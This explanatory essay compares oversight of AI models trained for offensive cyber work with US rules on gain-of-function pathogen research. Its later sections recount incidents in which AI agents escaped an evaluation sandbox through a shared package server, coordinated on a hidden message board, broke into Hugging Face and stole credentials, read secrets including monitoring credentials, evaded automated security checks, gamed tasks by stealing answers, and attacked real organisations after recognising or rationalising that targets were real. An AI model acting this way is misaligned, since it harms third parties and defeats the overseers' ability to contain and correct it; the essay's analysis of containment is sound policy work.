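# Governing AI Models Trained to Attack: What Carries Over from the Oversight of Enhanced Pathogens

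## What are attack models, and why do laboratories train them?

An attack model is an AI model that a laboratory has deliberately trained to be better at offensive work, or more willing to do it. Offensive work includes breaking into software and getting past the defences of other AI models. OpenAI released four such models for cybersecurity during 2026, and it has trained others that it never meant to release. It presents the work as mainly defensive, arguing that if a defender's model finds a flaw first, the software's maintainers can repair it before a criminal uses it.

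Biologists have argued over a similar practice for much longer. In gain-of-function research, they give an organism new or stronger traits, and the contested experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. Over roughly two decades, governments and research institutions have built up oversight of this work, with containment rules, review committees, controls on who may handle which pathogens, and occasional pauses. How much of this oversight would suit attack models depends on how a laboratory produces such a model and what it can do that an ordinary model cannot.

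### How a model learns to attack

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or retrain it by adjusting them further. Offensive skill, like most of a model's abilities, begins in general training. The model first learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing and computer code. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the score for each attempt determines how the weights are adjusted. Neither step has to involve hacking. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, its main model family of mid-2026, on diverse datasets, as it had its earlier models. But software flaws are mistakes in programs, so a model that can read a large program and work out why it misbehaves already has much of the skill an intruder needs.

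A laboratory that wants more than this trains the model further on offensive tasks. It puts the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching other systems, along with a program that contains a flaw. The model has to produce an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. One common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, borrowed from human hacking contests, in which the model proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text that only a successful intruder could read. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the result, in this case whether the model has retrieved the text. The laboratory can therefore run many attempts without a person to mark them.

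A model's skill is of little use to a customer or a tester if the model refuses to use it. Laboratories train general models to refuse certain requests, and this learned behaviour is part of the model's weights. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as monitoring and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and block the dangerous ones). Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its general model of September 2026, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised. To make an attack model, a laboratory instead trains the model to carry out work it would otherwise have refused.

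### Models for cybersecurity

OpenAI's Cyber series shows both kinds of training. GPT-5.4-Cyber came out in April 2026, followed by GPT-5.5-Cyber, then GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November. The August model is a retrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family. The accompanying announcement, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), describes two aims for the retraining. The first was to make the model better at specialised tasks, such as finding zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) and building exploit chains, which combine several flaws when one doesn't give enough control. The second was to make it refuse fewer risky requests that also have legitimate uses.

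The training greatly reduced refusals. OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced offensive work, including exploit chains, login bypasses and ways for an ordinary user to gain administrator powers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. When OpenAI removed Sol's outer classifiers, as it does for approved defenders, Sol's rate rose only to 2.0%. So for requests of this kind, the refusals came almost entirely from the weights, and removing them took retraining. Classifiers stay on the company's servers, but a thief who copied GPT-5.6-Cyber's weights would also get its permissive behaviour.

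One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Both a professional tester and a thief might want such a program. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused it, and Sol refused it both with and without the classifiers. The completion rate counts responses, so it can include code that doesn't work.

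ExploitGym is a better measure of skill. It gives an agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) a known flaw and checks whether the agent can turn it into an exploit that runs the attacker's chosen code. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on this test than both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The November model, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of GPT-6 Astra, and its lead over Astra is less clear. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI says the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, while the outside security laboratory Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger.

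VPNCentral reported in *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for the plain GPT-5.5. The two models were much closer on another benchmark, CyberGym, at 85.6% and 81.8%. The ExploitGym scores can't be compared with later ones because by August OpenAI had moved the test to a new, more secure set-up of its own.

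The retraining did not improve everything. OpenAI found GPT-5.6-Cyber better than Sol at discovering new flaws and judging their severity, but worse on a test that also rewards a good written report. The company attributed the lower score to the model's shorter, less detailed write-ups. On ExploitBench, the agent has to develop a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit while more of the browser's protections stay switched on. Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns, but doubling the limit narrowed the gap. Special training therefore adds skill unevenly, and it changes skill much less than it changes willingness.

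OpenAI has also used these models to look for flaws in widely used software. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could chain together, one to corrupt memory and the other to escape the sandbox V8 keeps around that memory. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. The same model found three critical flaws in a popular database and, in the kernel of a popular operating system, more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater privileges. According to Riley, an early search of the Firefox browser with the November model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. Without a matching search by a general model, it is hard to tell how many of these discoveries the special training contributed to.

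In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, while pursuing an assigned task. The incident prompted OpenAI to add another aim when it trained GPT-6 Cyber. The launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult assignment, surrounded it with supporting services that were deliberately easy to compromise, and counted an attack on any of them as a violation. Riley reports violations in 0.07% of graded runs, or about one in 1,400, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The rate fell to zero once OpenAI added its safety instructions. These results are good, but the test is based on the incident that prompted the training, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in different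 situations.

### Models that attack other models

Some attack models target other AI models. Their attacks are broadly either jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its refusals, or prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads while working for someone else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of both. Human testers can write such attacks, but only slowly, while a model can generate new attempts in bulk. New attempts are needed because a defence that holds against last month's attacks may fail against different ones.

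In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues, then mostly at DeepMind, used one language model to write test questions for another. They trained some versions of the questioner by reinforcement learning, and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot. In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker it had trained to find prompt injections that work against the web-browsing agent in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI uses the successful attacks to train the agent to resist them. An attacker of this kind may also work against models it wasn't trained to attack, so a stolen copy could be useful to people who want to attack those models.

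### Models retrained to show the worst case

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the classifiers and monitoring on its servers don't cover downloaded copies, and a skilled user can train the model to stop refusing. Testing the model as published would miss most of the danger. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as the attacker and retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

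For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment where it could act on its own. They then compared the retrained versions with other open and closed models. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both fields. (OpenAI requires stronger safeguards at two levels of dangerous capability, High and, above it, Critical.) gpt-oss added at most a little biological capability beyond that of other open-weight models.

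OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the work and agreed that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had not reached High even with the company's own training systems. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology evaluations. The company released gpt-oss but not the maliciously trained versions.

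This was a serious attempt at an upper bound, since few outsiders could match OpenAI's training methods in 2025. The bound may not hold, because published weights stay in circulation and somebody may retrain them years later with better techniques. The attack models most like gain-of-function experiments are those made for worst-case studies, because researchers create the dangerous version to learn how dangerous it could be.

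### Danger as a by-product

A general model can become dangerous without a special offensive version. OpenAI built Astra for science, programming and office work as well as security, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. Astra also found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

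OpenAI's models developed these abilities whether or not the company wanted them in a public product. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Sol had already caused a milder version of the same problem, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the whole GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6-Cyber had no role in the Hugging Face intrusion.

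Astra and GPT-6 Cyber therefore differ mostly in purpose and permissiveness. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests and GPT-6 Cyber to do authorised offensive work. A rule covering only models built to attack would leave out Astra, and a rule based on ability alone would leave out the retrained gpt-oss.

### The laboratories' reasons

Laboratories need to know how much harm a model could do, and testers cannot judge a model's ability from its refusal to do a task. OpenAI gave this as the reason for the set-up behind the Hugging Face incident. It was estimating the models' maximum cyber capabilities, so it ran them without the classifiers that block high-risk activity in its products. The worst-case study of gpt-oss went further for the same reason and also changed the model's weights.

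The case for finding flaws before attackers do rests on a forecast by OpenAI, which expects attackers to use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, sometimes with no human involved. It argues that defenders have a narrowing period in which to prepare. The repaired flaw in V8 is the sort of result it has in mind. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. When OpenAI announced the 400 or so kernel flaws, it was still working with others to disclose and fix them, so it held a list that attackers would want.

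An organisation may attack its own systems to test their defences before somebody else attacks them. A security firm may probe a bank's network with GPT-6 Cyber, and a developer may probe its own AI model with an automated attacker.

There is also a market for attack models. Axios reported that the leading models often refused defenders' requests, and security researchers complained that even GPT-5.5-Cyber kept turning them down. OpenAI responded with the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber. In a testimonial that OpenAI chose to publish, the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* lists the cyber models as a separately priced product for approved defenders. The company began more cautiously with GPT-6 Cyber,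 offering it to a small number of customers at first. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes that small number to fear of what the model could do in the wrong hands.

A laboratory that retrains a model only to test it can keep it on a few machines and delete it afterward, but a commercial model has to stay in service and accept instructions from outside the company for as long as customers pay for it.

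## How is research on enhanced pathogens overseen?

The United States oversees research on enhanced pathogens mainly by attaching conditions to federal grants, which pay for much of the country's biological research. Since 2004 the government has gone from advising extra review for some experiments to refusing to fund some of them. At each stage officials had to decide what makes an experiment dangerous. AI laboratories face the same difficulty with a general model like GPT-6 Astra that is also very good at hacking.

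"Gain of function" is too broad a category to regulate as a whole. As the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) points out, the term covers even mutations that occur in nature. The American policies have therefore tried to pick out a smaller, more dangerous part of the field.

### Two decades of definitions

In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed many vaccinated animals. The anthrax letters of the same year added to the alarm about biology and terrorism. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, and its 2004 report named seven kinds of experiment that needed review before they began. These were experiments that would:

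- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make it more virulent
- help it spread
- change which hosts it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- make it usable as a weapon

The Fink committee wanted scientists to do much of the reviewing themselves, beginning in the institutional biosafety committees that already examined genetic engineering work. The committee's list had no legal force, but most of its categories reappear in the American policies of 2012 and 2026.

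The government adopted its first formal policy in March 2012, during an international argument over experiments with bird flu. The policy covered dual use research of concern (DURC), life-science research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. It applied only to projects that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the plague bacterium, and that researchers could expect to produce one of seven effects. The list of effects combined several of the Fink committee's categories and added two: making a host population more susceptible to an agent, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

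Under the 2012 policy, federal agencies had to search their own grants for such projects. A companion policy in 2014 shifted much of this work to universities and other research institutions, which had to set up a review body and work with the funding agency on a plan to reduce the risks. As Medical Xpress (2014) reported, the new rules did not settle whether some studies should be done at all.

A fixed list lets a researcher tell at once whether a project's pathogen is on it. But it covers only the pathogens that somebody thought to include, and none of the 15 agents was a coronavirus.

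The 2017 framework dealt with this by describing the pathogen an experiment might create. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. If researchers could reasonably expect a project to produce an enhanced version by making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to weigh the project's risks and benefits before the department funded it. The framework also ended a funding pause that began in 2014. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. The older DURC rules stayed in force, so institutions had two systems to follow.

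The Biden administration merged them in May 2024. Category 1 of its policy extended the DURC approach to a much longer list of agents, including all select agents (the pathogens and toxins whose possession and use US law regulates). Category 2 covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", whatever organism the researchers started from, and required department-level review. It also lowered the threshold so that a pathogen that caused moderate disease could qualify. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the government chose the new name because "gain of function" was vague.

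This policy would have required special review for more studies, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described it as narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

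Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was then unclear whether the older policies still applied.

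The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, acted on the order in June. In its notice, NIH (2025) said it would end support for such research in countries of concern and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the policy and the reaction to it, reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. OSTP missed its deadline, as Reason (2025) reported that September, and the replacement came more than ten months late.

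### What the 2026 policy bans

OSTP approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, and the administration released it eight days later. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research is dangerous gain-of-function research if it passes two tests. It must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

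1. making the harmful consequences of a biological agent worse
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of an immunisation
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
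7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent

It must also be research that could have "significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund work that passes both tests.

The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 DURC policy. In 2012 they led to a review and applied to 15 agents, but in 2026 they lead to a ban and apply to biological toxins and any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing. OSTP also dropped the 2012 exception for disruption of immunity that had a clinical or agricultural justification.

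Because the list of agents is so wide, the second test has to separate dangerous work from ordinary microbiology. A laboratory that breeds drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to learn how a new drug might fail has produced the third outcome. Whether the government may fund the experiment then depends on whether it could have significant negative consequences for society. The U.S. Government policy gives two examples: a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. It also lists the release of hazardous information as a possible harm. It sets no numerical threshold. A footnote adds that a contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, should be weighed against the possible harm.

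The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Scientists worry that existing organisms would have no defence against them. The government also will not fund life-science research in countries of concern, or research by institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States. It may support other potentially threatening work in countries with inadequate oversight, but only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to manage it.

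Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves an entity of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine biology and artificial intelligence.

### From proposal to publication

Since 2014 the American system has followed roughly the same sequence. Officials define which work is dangerous, and researchers identify it in their own plans. Reviewers then decide what may go ahead, laboratories contain it, and staff report anything that goes wrong or changes the risk. Finally, authors and editors decide what to publish.

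Identifying dangerous gain-of-function research depends heavily on the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project. Before applying for a federal grant, the investigator must decide whether the work meets, or might meet, the definition of such research, and confirm the answer in writing. This means an applicant with an interest in getting the grant makes the first judgement about whether the project is too dangerous to fund. A designated official at the institution must certify the application. The funding agency reviews the investigators' statements, and a new federal board may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year.

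Projects that might produce one of the seven outcomes fall into a separate class, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government can fund after a review. Before applying, the investigator and a review body at the institution write an initial risk-benefit analysis. If the agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and review body prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and the federal board recommends whether to proceed. The board is supposed to make sure that the work does not fall into the banned class. The plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to keep it out of that class, along with safeguards such as strong cybersecurity and limits on who can enter the laboratory or handle its materials.

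Most of the containment rules predate the 2026 policy and remain in force. An institutional biosafety committee reviews the work and sets its containment conditions, including the biosafety level. Separate regulations govern select agents. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old guidelines on genetically engineered material with rules that would cover all biohazards and remove some requirements for low-risk research. The comment period closed on 19 October, and there was no final version by mid-November.

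During an experiment, the investigator must keep checking whether the results have changed its classification. If a federally funded project that the board has not reviewed begins to look like potential dangerous gain-of-function research, the U.S. Government policy requires the investigator to halt it, analyse the risks and benefits with the institution's review body, and inform the agency. If the work may have entered the banned class, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the agency and the institution within 24 hours.

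According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, institutions have 30 days to report significant problems in research with engineered genetic material, but they must immediately report any spill or accident that may have exposed someone in a high-containment laboratory.

The federal requirements are weakest at publication. A risk plan may require researchers to warn a journal before submitting a paper, and authors must describe their precautions if the journal asks. But the policy only suggests that editors consider a stricter review than usual.

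Breaking the rules carries severe penalties for an academic scientist. The investigator or institution may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Failing to recognise and report unexpected dangerous research can bring the same penalties as a deliberately false statement. Grant agreements must also make compliance a condition that matters to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly obtains its money through a false claim.

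### The November deadline

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, gave mid-November as the date for implementing the policy. Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. NIH seems to have missed that deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, includes an NIH notice from 16 November but no NIH guidance on the policy, which is still on its watchlist of future changes. The policy also gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance specific to their missions.

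The delay matters because the 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new reviews. NIH confirmed in its notices that the research it had paused would stay paused until its own requirements were in place. So far, the policy has therefore prolonged the pause even for projects that the new board might approve.

### The argument over the wording

The policy's supporters in government see its prohibition as its main achievement. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research and tied it to a promise of strong and transparent oversight he had made at his confirmation hearing. The part of HHS responsible for emergency preparedness presents it as a single, clear standard. The policy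 is based on the argument that the possible benefits of some experiments do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do them in any circumstances.

There is a reasonable case for banning some experiments rather than only reviewing them. Reason notes that critics had long said the earlier policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. Under those policies, an agency that wanted the results of an experiment could also approve it. A ban prevents the agency from doing so, provided that people can tell which experiments it covers.

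The American Society for Microbiology, whose members include scientists who do this research, doubts that they can. In its statement of 29 July, ASM (2026) supported robust oversight but objected to the broad definitions, the high penalties and the ambiguous line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research. It predicted that the ban would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease.

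Some infection control specialists had similar concerns. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. Vangie Dennis, another consultant in the article, was more favourable and saw the policy as an attempt to reduce risk while maintaining support for science.

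Lipsitch, now at Stanford, was less satisfied than he had been in 2024. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to discourage all research involving infectious diseases.

The policy's wording gives some support to both of Lipsitch's worries. Research falls into the banned class if it has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes, and into the reviewable class if it has the potential to produce one. The policy explains potential as a likelihood that experts would consider "non-trivial", but it doesn't explain where a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk, although that line separates work the government may fund from work it may not. An anxious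 university could treat almost any experiment on drug resistance as too risky to propose. A more confident investigator could place a dangerous experiment in the reviewable class, or cite a future vaccine to argue that the benefits outweigh the harm.

The policy also contradicts itself on potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, the class subject to review. It allows the government to fund this research under a risk mitigation plan, but its definitions state that such a plan is not a way to allow "the performance of DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, this would rule out the work that the review is meant to permit.

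ASM is therefore right about the ambiguity, but its prediction about outbreaks is harder to judge before agencies have applied the definitions. Officials may read the definitions broadly, judging by the tuberculosis projects they suspended. Tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Huxiu reports that officials also suspended antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. However, officials chose those projects under the 2025 order, which had its own definition, and the new board could take a narrower view.

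Canada avoids some of these difficulties by regulating the possession and handling of pathogens. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, a laboratory generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada to work with any but the lowest-risk human pathogens, whoever funds the research. An institution applying for a research licence must explain how it will identify and manage dual-use risks, and people with access to the most security-sensitive agents need a government clearance. The agency can inspect laboratories, attach conditions to a licence, and suspend or revoke it. Canadian officials can therefore restrict a dangerous project without first deciding whether it counts as gain-of-function research.

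## Can an attack model be contained like a pathogen?

After officials approve an experiment on a pathogen, biologists still have to keep it in the laboratory. They use several barriers at once, so that one torn glove or leaking pipe doesn't start an outbreak. AI laboratories adopted the same approach in earnest in the summer of 2026, after models from four companies attacked real organisations during security tests. Several barriers are better than one for models too, but they protect less against a model than against a pathogen, because a model can search them for weaknesses.

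### Biosafety levels and their record

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH describe four biosafety levels in a shared manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*:

- BSL-1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Staff work at an open bench and wash their hands afterward.
- BSL-2 is for moderate hazards such as Salmonella. The laboratory limits who may enter, and staff use a ventilated safety cabinet for anything that might splash or produce a fine spray.
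- BSL-3 is for pathogens that people can catch by breathing and that may kill them, such as tuberculosis bacteria. Staff open samples only in cabinets, behind two sets of doors, in rooms where the air flows inward.
- BSL-4 is for the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola virus, which often have no good treatment. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through the gloves of a sealed cabinet, and the laboratory filters its air and sterilises its waste.

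The biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the pathogen. During the covid pandemic, American laboratories could test patients' swabs at BSL-2 but needed BSL-3 to grow the virus.

The barriers should not depend on one another. A cabinet protects the person using it even if the building's airflow fails, and the airflow protects the neighbours if somebody drops a flask outside the cabinet. If each of three barriers fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together about one time in a million. Real barriers fail together more often than this, since a single power cut can stop the fans in both the cabinet and the building.

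Nobody knows how often pathogens escape, because there is no worldwide register of laboratory accidents. The best count, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024), draws on journals and news reports. It lists 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes. One type of Salmonella caused about half the infections. The true numbers must be higher, because many accidents never reach a journal or a newspaper.

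American figures on select agents are more complete because laboratories have to report accidents involving these agents. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) counted 727 reports of theft, loss or release between 2004 and 2010. Eleven people were infected and none of them infected anyone else, so most failures in these laboratories did not spread beyond the worker involved.

The exceptions can be very serious. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In Beijing in 2004, SARS virus left a high-containment laboratory when staff wrongly believed they had inactivated it. Researchers caught it, and in all nine people fell ill and one died. CDC staff made a similar mistake with anthrax in 2014 and sent live bacteria to laboratories with weaker protection, though nobody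 became ill. At Pirbright in England in 2007, foot-and-mouth virus probably leaked from an old drain that two neighbouring facilities shared, and it infected nearby farms.

Containment failed in Beijing, at the CDC and at Pirbright because people relied on a step that nobody had properly checked, or on a shared service outside the main barriers, not because a cabinet or airlock failed. AI laboratories made both mistakes in 2026.

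### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best evidence so far on how well a laboratory can contain a capable model. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size, on ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that model carried out most of the intrusion.

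OpenAI does not describe either model as specially trained for offence, so neither was strictly an attack model. But to measure the most they could do, the company ran them without the classifiers, safety instructions and automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products, so containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

Each run had its own isolated environment, usually with no direct internet connection. The agents still needed ordinary software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal server. Many runs shared this server and even a login. The agents got out through the server, much as the virus at Pirbright got out through the shared drain.

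According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no access to Google Drive. The agent tried to get the files through the package server and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the server asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access at around the same time.

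On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the server. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its internal network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The activity continued for another week, until it caused the server to fail late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised user account and signs that the agents had full control. They took the server offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and withdrew the shared login from new runs. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the message board was. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations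 on 7 July.

A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They built a new message board on the repaired server and found more flaws in the server. Some agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found login tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

On 11 July the agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers (the machines that process datasets for the site's users) and taken full control of at least one server. They had also copied four private code repositories and private test material, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts,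 private network and internal messaging system. One agent changed a private repository, but the change did not reach the live product.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own models.

OpenAI found the connection through an alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. The alert concerned a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. According to the report's timeline, responders began to stop the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had sent the alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compared what they knew.

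The decision of 27 June mattered most, because the alarm had worked and the responders had correctly identified its source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes what the company already knew by then. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The 2026 policy on pathogens requires investigators to halt an unreviewed project and tell the funding agency if it unexpectedly begins to look dangerous. OpenAI had no equivalent rule, so whoever was on call had to decide.

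The agents were trying to pass a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI's reviewers saw such probing become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

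CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded that alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, had failed as much as security had. An outside assessment by the evaluation group METR and the safety laboratory Redwood Research supports this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, they found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding people.

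### Tests with the internet left on

The agents in the Hugging Face case had to break out of a closed network, but in tests run by Irregular, the security firm that later evaluated GPT-6 Astra, the network was already open. In the test scenario, a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a made-up company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm had left internet access on by mistake and that the made-up company's name happened to match a real web domain. In a few runs, models attacked the real site.

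Anthropic discovered its part in this after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, all in Irregular's environment, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Each of the three models reacted differently when it met signs that this was untrue:

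- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
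- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

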